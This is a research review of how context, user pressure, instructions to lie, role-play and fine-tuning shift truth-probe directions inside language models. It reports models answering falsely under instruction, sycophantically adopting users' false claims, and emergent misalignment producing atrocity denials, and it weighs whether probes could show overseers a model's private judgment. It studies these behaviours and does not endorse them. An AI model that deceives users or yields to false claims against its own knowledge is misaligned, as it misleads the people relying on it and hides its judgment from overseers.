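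A second set of questions described pictures that weren't shown to the model. The premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". What the prompt said about the premise made little difference to the scores. On one probe fitted with premises, hypotheses that followed from the premise scored 0.90 when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.81 when it called it incorrect. The model had no independent information about the pictures, so the probe was probably responding more to the related content of the two sentences than to whether the premise was supposed to be true.

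In one experiment on Llama2-13B, the researchers kept the prompt the same but took premises it called correct and moved their activations toward "false" along the probe's direction. Scores then fell for hypotheses that followed from the premises and rose for hypotheses that contradicted them, by at most about ten percentage points. This favors provisional updating, because the model seems to use a premise's position along the direction when it evaluates later statements. But the researchers made this change at the word "correct" and the period after it, so it may have worked by making later layers process "correct" as "incorrect".

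### Genuine passages and wrong examples

Probes fitted on plain statements can also classify answers that depend on a passage. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on simple facts about topics such as cities and animals, then applied them to Llama-3.1-8B as it read a passage followed by an answer or a summary. The probes generalized to science questions, yes-or-no questions and news summaries.

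Bao and colleagues point out that an answer can agree with a passage and still be factually wrong if the passage is false. Their question-answering tests can't show whether the probes tracked agreement with the passage or factual correctness, because the passages were ordinary and the answers they supported were usually also true. The news summaries test agreement with the text somewhat better, since a model is less likely to have stored the details of a particular story.

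They also put worked examples in front of multiple-choice questions. The probes did almost equally well whether all five examples were correct or the last three were wrong. So a few errors earlier in the prompt don't necessarily make a probe much worse at classifying the final answer.

Such errors can still change what the model writes. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama3-8B complete factual sentences and found that the correct word was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering the model toward "true" at layer 11 tended to make the correct word more likely again. This fits their account of how truth directions arise, which assumes that false statements tend to occur together and would also explain why context moves these directions. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both marked as not having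 happened about twice as often as chance would predict.

The position of a falsehood may also affect how well probes work. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) tested probes fitted on plain statements on conversations in which the model lies. The probes worked well on short conversations that ended with the lie, but less well when the lie came earlier.

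### How context turns and stretches truth vectors

Instead of applying one probe everywhere, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, computed a separate vector for each statement. They instructed a model to support the statement in one prompt and to refute it in another, so that one completion was true and the other false. The truth vector $v$ is the difference between the activations just before the two completions. They computed it with a passage ($v_c$) and without one ($v_{nc}$), and measured the angle between the two:

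$$\theta = \arccos \frac{v_c \cdot v_{nc}}{\lVert v_c \rVert \, \lVert v_{nc} \rVert}$$

In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the angle between the two vectors was nearly 90 degrees in the early layers and much smaller in the middle ones. In later layers it stayed level or grew again, depending on the passages, but it never reached zero. Context also usually made the vectors longer, pushing the two completions further apart. In Llama-3.1-8B's final layer, this happened with seven of the eight sets of passages.

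Passages that contradicted stored knowledge turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. Adarsh and colleagues also compared the passages with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to Wikipedia paragraphs. In Llama's final layer, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did, while agreeing passages showed no consistent difference from irrelevant text. Having more text in the prompt therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of a contradiction.

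Neither the angle nor the change in length depends on which completion is true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both vectors but leave their lengths and the angle between them the same. The researchers measured how context changes the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to refute it. That concerns what the model is about to say, so it is weak evidence about whether the model has updated. The changes also had no consistent relation to the probabilities of the model's answers.

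### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked truth directions through whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and gave each one to the model twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No". They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the answer word to separate factual from non-factual answers. Supplying both answers let them see how the model represented an answer it wouldn't have given.

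They summarized the results as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the other answer. If the probe gives the factual answer to the question about sound, "No", a score of 3 and gives "Yes" a score of −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. A change that shifts both scores equally has no effect on the margin, so a negative margin means that the probe ranks the answers in the wrong order, not just that it gives every answer a lower score.

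In the first experiment, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model plays along and answers two sample questions wrongly, claiming, for example, that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The margin for general science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction fitted in the same way for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, though with more noise.

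This short exchange probably did not persuade Gemma that sound travels through a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which behavior was correct, which had only coincided with the facts. So they refitted it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labeling every answer by whether it was factually true. Like the mixed probe that Jayabahu fitted on allies and rivals, the new probe had to separate truth from the answer that fit the prompt, so it should no longer reverse just because the model is told to reverse its answers.

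### Conversations that reverse the score

They then applied the new probe to two longer conversations. One was a published conversation with another model about whether that model was conscious. In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. They put both conversations into Gemma's context as though Gemma had written the replies, and tested it with two kinds of questions at different points.

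The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. One of these was "Do you experience qualia?", which asks whether the model has subjective experiences. The researchers count "No" as the factual answer, but by the end the probe favored "Yes". Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as their accuracy shows:

| Questions about | No earlier text | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
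|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The probe's failure after these conversations shows that the refit guaranteed little. Opposite day reverses every answer by an explicit rule, while the conversations changed the answers on one subject without one. A probe can learn to discount the rule and still track what the model would say as the speaker in the conversation. The chakras questions are more convincing evidence than the questions about a model's consciousness, because the right answers to the consciousness questions are disputed.

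The effect doesn't depend on who wrote the assistant's replies. When Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness, the margin changed in a similar way. The margin also reversed in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma but hardly changed in the 4-billion-parameter one. Three models from the same family are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in these results that larger models have more stable truth directions.

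Probes trained with contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction without using truth labels, often did worse than chance after a long conversation, even on general facts.

Steering was also unreliable. In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted a direction just before the answer that made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" in an empty context. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made it more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras. On the consciousness questions, the intervention had similar effects before and after the conversation. A steering method that works on short prompts, or even in one long conversation, may not have the intended effect in the next one.

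### Stories, arguments and corrections

The false claims in these conversations appeared in the model's own turns. To test whether such claims were enough to change the margin, Lampinen and colleagues used conversations in which a user asks for a science-fiction story and the model writes one. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the margin for questions about that subject. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the earlier conversations did.

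Two explanations predict this result. One is that the direction encodes what is correct to say, since the correct answer to a question about the sun is still the factual one after a story about people in the sun. The other is provisional updating, since readers don't normally treat fiction as evidence about the world. The stories also differed from the conversations in content and format, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the fictional framing.

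Stronger evidence comes from a conversation in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. The earlier arguments from both sides were still in the context, and a reader who had updated on them would have no reason to change position each time the speaker changed, but the answer that the current speaker ought to give did change each time.

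Lampinen and colleagues likewise interpret the changes as role-play rather than as changes in the model's knowledge or beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tries to distinguish merely playing a role from having internalized it.

A correction added to the end of the chakras conversation partly undid the change. In this extra exchange, the user says the conversation was an evaluation and asks the model to report any problems with its replies, and the model criticizes them. The margin for chakras questions moved back toward the facts but stayed on the wrong side. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts also shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. A smaller margin therefore doesn't necessarily mean less accurate answers.

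### Instructions to answer falsely

An instruction to lie makes clear which answer the prompt calls for, so researchers can look for where in the network that answer diverges from the true one. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) did this in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, using LLaMA-2-70B-chat and easy true-or-false questions. They trained truth probes on the outputs of individual attention heads under an honest prompt and tested them under a lying prompt, then did the reverse.

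Many probes transferred well before about layer 23, with accuracies up to 90%. In later layers, many were reliably wrong, with accuracies as low as 10%, and the honest and lying probes pointed in nearly opposite directions. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the estimate in layers 19 to 23. The late reversal resembles what Jayabahu found for rivals.

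They also copied attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run. Copying them in layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%, and copying only 46 selected heads in those layers raised it to 83% on one set of questions. These layers therefore help determine the model's answer, but this doesn't show that the model still represented the correct answer while lying, because the copied activations came from a run in which it was about to give that answer. The transfer of the probes in the earlier layers is better evidence for that.

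Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of probe. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" under three prompts: one that demanded a truthful assessment, one that was neutral, and one that told the model to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. They fitted a separate probe for each prompt and layer to predict the answer the instruction called for, "True" or "False".

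The probes were accurate under all three prompts, and their accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the model's "factual signal is preserved" and that the lie comes from a late change in which word the model selects. They acknowledge that the probes can't prove this causally.

The probes support only a weak version of the inference. Under the deceptive prompt, the called-for answer is always the opposite of the truth:

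| Statement | Truth | Label for the probe under the truthful prompt | Label for the probe under the deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | "True" | "False" |
| Tokyo is in France | false | "False" | "True" |

A probe can predict these labels only if the activations differ between true and false statements, so in that sense they still contain information about the facts. But a model that follows the instruction must have this information, since it couldn't otherwise answer "False" to the true statements and "True" to the false ones. The probe may have detected only which word the model is about to output, in which case an overseer would have no separate record of the truth to read.

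Long and colleagues also argue that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the answer that each of the three prompts calls for. The accuracies don't establish this, because they fitted separate probes for the three prompts. Such a boundary would also count against their conclusion. It would put "Tokyo is in Japan" on the "True" side under the truthful prompt and on the "False" side under the deceptive one, so it would track the answer rather than the fact. To show that a factual judgment survives the instruction, a probe has to keep classifying a statement the same way while the answer reverses, as some of the early probes in LLaMA-2 did.

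Llama sometimes disobeyed the deceptive prompt, correctly answering about 10% of the simple statements and 32% of the negated ones. These cases could also help separate a probe that reads the planned word from one that reads the truth, because the word the model wrote differed from the word the instruction called for.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features under the deceptive prompt differed sharply from those under the truthful prompt, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama, while the truthful and neutral prompts gave nearly the same features. These comparisons averaged over whole datasets that mixed true and false statements, so the differences may reflect the instruction to be dishonest rather than any change in how the model represents a particular fact. They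 could help detect that a model is under such an instruction, but they don't show what the model would otherwise have said.

### Which reading fits better

The opposite-day result and the two-sided argument favor the reading that the direction encodes what is correct to say. *Not One Belief* (2026) supports this reading for disagreements with users, since its frozen probe moved with the answer the model kept. The clearest support for provisional updating is the experiment in which changing a premise changed the score of a conclusion. General facts survived the chakras conversation, which fits both readings, because a person would still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum whether they had come to believe in chakras or were only speaking as a believer.

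Both readings could also be right at different depths of the network. When a model is directly instructed to lie, probes seem to read the truth in earlier layers and the instructed answer in later ones, so an overseer might do better to probe an earlier layer. That seems not to help with the conversations, since Gemma's scores were reversed from the first layers where factual and non-factual answers could be separated, and stayed reversed through the later layers. This comparison is only suggestive because it involves different models and different places in the text. One possible explanation is that a model can apply an instruction to lie after it has evaluated a claim, while a conversation in which it has already taken a position changes the evaluation itself.

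## Agreeing with a user compared with changing an internal judgment

Models are most commonly told something false by a user. Suppose a model answers that the capital of France is Paris, the user replies "I think it's Tokyo", and the model says "You're right, it's Tokyo." The model may have changed its judgment, or it may have agreed while its activations still favor Paris. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up an answer it otherwise gets right because a user seems to disagree. The term suggests that the model's internal judgment has not changed, but this needs to be tested.

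### Separating the objection from the answer

A user who replies "I think it's Tokyo" both objects to the model's answer and supplies another. Tran separated the two in *Not One Belief* by asking open models short factual questions, keeping each first answer, and varying only the user's next message. On 200 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B first got 119 right and 81 wrong. The table shows how many of those answers then changed.

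| The user's next message | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

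The request to answer again included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong. A bare "Again, briefly" led the model to correct only four answers, so that instruction doesn't explain why so little changed. Most cases in which the model seemed to abandon a right answer after being told the right answer were scoring errors.

Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because the user supplies one, not because the user objects. This holds when the model corrects a wrong answer, but an objection that offered no alternative also made it abandon 71 of the 119 right answers. How often this happens varies a lot between studies. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and an explicit false counterclaim changed 15% to 34%.

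When the user stated an answer without objecting to Qwen's, Qwen accepted it 70% of the time if it was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong, even though in the second case Qwen had just given the right answer itself. So when Qwen corrects a mistake after being told the right answer, that is poor evidence that the user reminded it of something it knew. Adding an objection made the wrong answer less persuasive. The reason isn't obvious, since an objection alone lowered Qwen's accuracy considerably.

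Tran then tried to repair the 81 errors that had survived one re-ask. Asking again through the fifth turn repaired two, while starting a fresh chat or offering an option to abstain repaired none. Stating the right answer repaired 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. Follow-up tests on four models, one with 32 billion parameters, gave broadly the same result.

The zero for a fresh chat is not very informative, because the model always chose its most likely next word and should therefore give the same answer to the same question in a new conversation. When given the option to abstain, Qwen declined to answer 94% of the questions it had persistently got wrong, but also 62% of those it had got right. This suggests it had some information about which answers were unreliable, but the results give no evidence that it was withholding correct answers.

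### Four measures of confidence in the same conversations

If one internal degree of belief lay behind each answer, different measures of confidence should rise and fall together. Tran took four from the same conversations:

- Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is.
- Likelihood is how probable the model finds the words of its own answer, averaged over the tokens.
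- The frozen probe, which Tran fitted on first answers, predicts whether an answer is right from the last layer's activations.
- P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" rather than "false" when asked whether its answer is true.

These are the average changes from the first answer to the second in Qwen2.5-7B:

| The user's next message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
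|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell even when the user agreed with the model or corrected it. Other models didn't show this drop, but their measures also gave conflicting results.

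The frozen probe's output rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong when the question was asked again and by 0.64 on answers that became right after a correction. A measure of truth should have risen only in the second case. Tran therefore interprets the probe as tracking the model's current answer.

However, those figures come from the questions Tran used to fit the probe. The probe classified them almost perfectly, so wrong answers started with scores near 0 and could hardly fall. On held-out questions, the rise for persistent errors was clear only in Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.32. Llama-3-8B gave some support after Tran cut off its run-on answers, but the result did not hold in four other models. The result is therefore weak evidence about truth probes in general.

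The best hint in this study that a model can agree without being convinced comes from P(True), the probability the model gives that its answer is true. When the user talked Qwen out of a right answer, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so the new answers averaged at most 0.15. P(True) also ranked right answers above wrong ones equally well before and after this pressure, with an AUROC of about 0.86, while the AUROC for likelihood and the probe fell from 0.85 to about 0.64. However, this evidence comes from 30 answers by one small model, and it shows only that two of the model's outputs disagree, not which of them is the belief.

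Stated confidence may not measure how likely a model judges its answer to be true. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models learned only afterward that they could either show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In nearly every combination of model and question set, the ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities of the answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did. After Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that these probabilities explained, the remainder still predicted the decision but had almost no relation to correctness. If a model reports less confidence after a user objects, it may therefore be less ready to stand by an answer such as "Paris" even though it judges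 the answer no less likely to be true.

### Whether models agree in order to please

People tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, so training on ratings may teach models to agree in order to please users. A model that does this should agree less when the user can't see its reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and on Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took exam questions that the models answered correctly and added a user's claim that a plausible wrong option was right. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The false claim changed the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, although the models understood the difference.

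The same false claim also influenced the models when it came from a source other than the user. An expert, a textbook or a lookup tool had more influence than the user, and sources described as having a better record had more influence than those with a worse one. When the user and a trusted source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. The user had slightly more influence than a neutral third party, however.

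Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mainly ordinary updating on the context, with too much weight given to the user's word. Their results are good evidence against calculated flattery. But a model could also have learned to go along with claims in its prompt no matter who reads the reply, and using a private grader can't distinguish that habit from a real change of judgment.

They also looked for a shared mechanism in two smaller open models. In each, they set to zero 1,000 of the model's billions of weights, chosen to suppress agreement with users' false claims. The models then deferred to users less often and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with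 new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviors seem to share only part of their mechanism.

Low sycophancy is hard to interpret because a model that resists false claims may resist correct ones too. On a mix of false and correct suggestions from a user, Opus 5 adopted 21% and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. For suggestions from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%.

### True and false agreement inside the network

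When a model repeats a user's claim, the reply can look the same whether the claim is true or false. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared the model's activations in the two cases, using arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model got right under a neutral prompt. They counted agreement with a user who says that 18 − 12 = 5 as sycophantic, and agreement with a user who says 6 as genuine. For each kind of agreement, they computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer between replies of that kind and all other replies.

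In Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10 and were nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a similarity of 0.07. They partly realigned from layer 30. In layers 20 to 30, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement almost perfectly. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

The simplest explanation is that one set of replies is false and the other is true. "18 − 12 = 5" is false and "18 − 12 = 6" is true whatever the user has said, so a model could represent that difference without representing any disagreement with the user. When the model wrote its own replies, it almost never agreed with a false claim in these data, so the researchers presumably supplied the sycophantic replies.

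Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the model. Adding the sycophantic direction increased agreement with false claims by an average of 17 percentage points across layers and changed the other behaviors by about one point. This doesn't establish that sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate mechanisms, because the model already agreed with every true claim. Even a direction that meant only "agree with the user" couldn't have raised that rate. Similarly, subtracting the genuine direction couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero.

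A harder set of questions mostly avoids this problem, because the unsteered model agreed with misinformation on them about half the time. Steering was still selective, though less so. However, the researchers didn't check that the model knew the answers to those questions.

### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) located where a user's opinion takes effect inside a model. They copied activations from a neutral prompt into one where the user stated a wrong answer and the model adopted it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the answer formed only from layer 17. A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the false agreement and hardly affected accuracy on neutral prompts. Eight of the ten most important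 heads were the same when the user described the answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest element.

These early heads encoded the user's answer but did not strongly encode the correct one. The later heads then retrieved the user's answer. So a stated opinion seems to redirect the model's search before the model has settled on an answer. That is hard to describe as knowing the correct answer and overruling it, though the correct answer could still be present elsewhere in the network.

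The model's response to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" relied on mostly different heads, with only four of the top ten in common. This agrees with Tran's finding that an objection and a supplied answer have different effects. Several of the heads encoded the correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. That would be closer to the model knowing the correct answer but deferring to the user. But the correct answer is already in the conversation as the model's first reply, so the heads may just be reading it from there.

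Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the strongest case that a model can agree with a user while internally judging the user's claim false. In twelve open models, many of the same attention heads responded to false statements and to users' false opinions. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false opinions from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%.

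The title claims more than this evidence supports. Pandey found the heads by comparing prompts where the user was wrong with prompts where the user was right, so the heads probably reflect the truth of the claim, as Chen and colleagues point out. Gemma also did not agree with most false opinions, and the average signal may come mainly from those cases. Silencing the heads made the model agree more, so the signal seems to reduce agreement, and the model may agree with false opinions precisely when the signal is weak. To show that models register an error and agree anyway, Pandey would need to find the signal at full strength in the cases where they agree.

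In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared replies that abandoned a correct answer with replies that defended it after the same expression of doubt. A probe on Gemma-3-4B distinguished them with up to 99.6% accuracy, though it may have relied on wording, since one kind of reply apologizes and the other argues. Steering the model at the places where such probes were most accurate had erratic effects. Steering selected attention heads worked better, raising accuracy after the challenge from 43% to 54%. An instruction to stay truthful raised it to 48%. The steering direction overlapped little with known truth directions, which suggests that it encodes yielding to the user more than it encodes the facts.

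Matters of opinion offer another check, because they have no correct answer that the model could represent internally while agreeing with the user. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) fitted probes on conversations in which a model either dropped or kept a neutral position. In Gemma-3-12B, these probes also detected when the model gave way on facts, with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.70 in Llama-3.1-8B. So at least in Gemma, a good sycophancy probe need not be detecting hidden knowledge that the user is wrong.

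Researchers can follow the change as it happens in models that reason before they answer. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) measured the odds of the correct answer against the user's after each sentence of reasoning. In one case, a user asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates, mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, and suggests tidal waves. The model at first favors earthquakes and volcanoes, but after a sentence about the village, the log odds drop from +5.4 to −2.4. Duszenko found that agreement generally built up during the reasoning and wasn't already settled by the prompt. The odds measure only what the model would answer at each point and give no evidence of a steady private judgment behind those answers.

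### What would show private disagreement

It isn't enough for a probe to separate sycophantic from genuine agreement. An overseer also can't fall back on a general truth probe, since the ones Ying and colleagues tested did little better than chance on sycophantic lies. To conclude that a model privately disagrees, we would need several controls:

- The model has to know the answer. Duszenko asked each question ten times without pressure and kept those the model got right more than half the time, which is a fairly low bar. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) kept only facts that the instruction-tuned version of its smallest model judged correctly, which doesn't directly check each larger model.
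- The user's message has to cause the change. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays the same conversation with the line of pressure deleted, which shows how often an answer changes just because someone asks again.
- The claim has to be equally false in both groups. Researchers can compare replies that accept a false claim with replies that reject the same claim, and test the probe before the wording of the reply gives the difference away.
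- Some of the false claims should be ones the model itself mistakenly accepts. If it agrees that the capital of Australia is Sydney because it learned that in training, it has no contrary judgment to hide. A probe for private disagreement should separate this from agreement with a claim the model knows to be false.
- The correct answer must not be available elsewhere in the conversation, or the probe may only be finding a copy of the model's first reply.

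The comparisons above don't include the fourth control. It is the most direct test because the model agrees with a falsehood in both cases and only its own prior judgment differs. Even if a probe passed, that wouldn't show that the model uses this judgment. Researchers could test this by letting the model agree that the capital of France is Tokyo, then asking it to book a flight to visit the French parliament. If it books a flight to Paris, and changing the activations the probe reads makes it book one to Tokyo instead, its earlier agreement probably didn't reflect what it was relying on.

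## Role-play and belief

A model prompted to speak as Aristotle will say that the Sun goes around the Earth, without any pressure from the user. Most people would call that acting, but we can't assume that a model's internal judgments stay the same while it plays a part. Gemma's truth scores for chakras, for example, reversed while it was speaking as a believer in them. Two studies from 2026 tested this with personas, which are characters that a prompt or further training gives to a model.

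### Falsehoods that Darwin would accept or reject

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black used 15 historical personas, because historians know fairly well what people in the past believed. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides. The other five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, another language model wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. These examples are for Darwin:

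| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift across the Earth. |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement, which cover similar topics. If playing Darwin changes only the model's output, a truth probe should score both kinds similarly.

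The researchers put Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Qwen3-8B into character in four ways:

- A system prompt described the person, the period and the limits of the person's knowledge.
- Up to 32 example questions and answers gave facts about the person's life without a name.
- Light fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- Character training followed the three stages of *Open Character Training* (2025). The researchers write a "constitution" that describes the character, train the model to prefer replies that fit it, and then fine-tune the model on descriptions of itself written in character.

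With a system prompt or light fine-tuning, Llama answered in character at least 98% of the time when asked for its name, birthplace or occupation. When given 32 examples instead, it did so only half the time.

The researchers fitted truth probes on the simple statements from Marks and Tegmark. They then placed each claim in a user message and read the activations at its last token. Raw probe scores aren't comparable across models, so they rescaled them:

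$$z = \frac{s - m_{\text{false}}}{m_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $s$ is the raw score, and $m_{\text{false}}$ and $m_{\text{true}}$ are the average scores of ordinary false and true statements in the same model. A typical false statement therefore scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so the researchers fitted a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

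They also used two tests of belief depth, which is how far a model stands by a claim and relies on it. In the first, they wrote the claim into the model's own turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

### How far training moves the probe

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, then tested them on 13 other kinds of claims, including denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

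These are the results for Llama, with the probe at layer 56:

| Training | Probe shift beyond that of control claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | −0.03 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.27 | 56% | 82% |

The control claims for the personas are the falsehoods that the persona would reject. The control claims for emergent misalignment are ordinary factual errors, and the shift occurs on claims about atrocities. System prompts and examples also moved the probe little, and models given them stood by the claims even less often than models that had been lightly fine-tuned.

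After light fine-tuning, falsehoods that the persona would accept scored 0.43, and truths it would accept scored 0.86. The fine-tuning had raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05. It was already well above 0, presumably because outdated science is more plausible to the model than the simple errors that define 0 on the scale.

The paper also gives a shift of +0.12 for character training, but that figure comes from layer 30, where Llama's original probe did no better than chance on statements in chat format. At layer 56 its AUROC was 0.92, so that layer is more reliable.

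The fine-tuned models could withdraw a claim while staying in character. In an example from the accompanying post, a model playing Darwin asserts that the aether carries light, then backs down with "I confess I am no physicist". Backing down may be partly good acting, since the prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. But modesty can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned models stood by 65% of the true claims that their persona would accept and almost none of the false claims that it would reject.

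Character training seems to go deeper. The trained Llama models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The size of the internal change is uncertain, however, because character training turned the truth direction a long way. The shift at layer 56 was only 0.04 with the original probe, but 0.39 when the researchers kept that probe's direction and reset 0 and 1 for each trained model. All three estimates are positive, so there is probably some change, but I wouldn't put much weight on the third, 0.20, in particular. In Qwen, the choice of probe even affected which method produced the larger shift. Character training did with newly fitted probes (0.09 against 0.05), and light fine-tuning did with the original probe (0.09 against 0.05).

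The evidence for emergent misalignment is stronger in this respect, since its shift grew when the researchers used the original probe. Denials of atrocities moved most in all three models. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference from role-play either. The researchers trained Llama with the same settings on about 7,000 examples of either bad medical advice or answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. The model trained on medical advice had a probe shift of 0.44 and stood by 46% of the claims, compared with 0.17 and 3% for the Lovelace model.

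It is less clear that all of this amounts to a change of belief. Some of the claims are value judgments, such as that Hitler was a visionary leader, so a higher score may partly reflect approval. That objection doesn't apply to the denials, which are factual. A bigger problem is that the misaligned models often stood by false claims of every kind, including ordinary errors like "Paris is the capital city of Germany", for which Llama's probe score hardly moved. For these models, standing by a claim was therefore poor evidence that its probe score had changed. Llama stood by only 35% of the true statements, so it wasn't simply standing by everything.

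### Why the persona's own falsehoods score higher

With the original probe, every way of inducing a persona left the falsehoods it would accept scoring above the ones it would reject. Without a persona, the two kinds had nearly the same score. It would be natural to conclude that playing Darwin makes the aether seem truer to the model, but that is not quite what happened. The system prompt lowered the scores of all kinds of statements, and it lowered those of the persona's own falsehoods least. These are the average changes at layer 30, in the probe's raw units:

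| Kind of statement | Change under the system prompt |
|---|---|
| False, and the persona would accept it | −0.91 |
| False, and the persona would reject it | −1.88 |
| True, and the persona would accept it | −1.61 |

The difference between the two kinds of falsehood was similar at layer 56 (0.86). This figure isn't on the 0-to-1 scale, so it doesn't mean that the persona's falsehoods moved most of the way to "true".

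Sturgeon and colleagues interpret the difference as a small, selective shift toward the persona's view of the world. The probe may instead be partly measuring how well a statement fits the text before it. For example, a claim about the aether fits a prompt about a Victorian naturalist better than a claim that the Sun orbits the Earth does. The researchers accept that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

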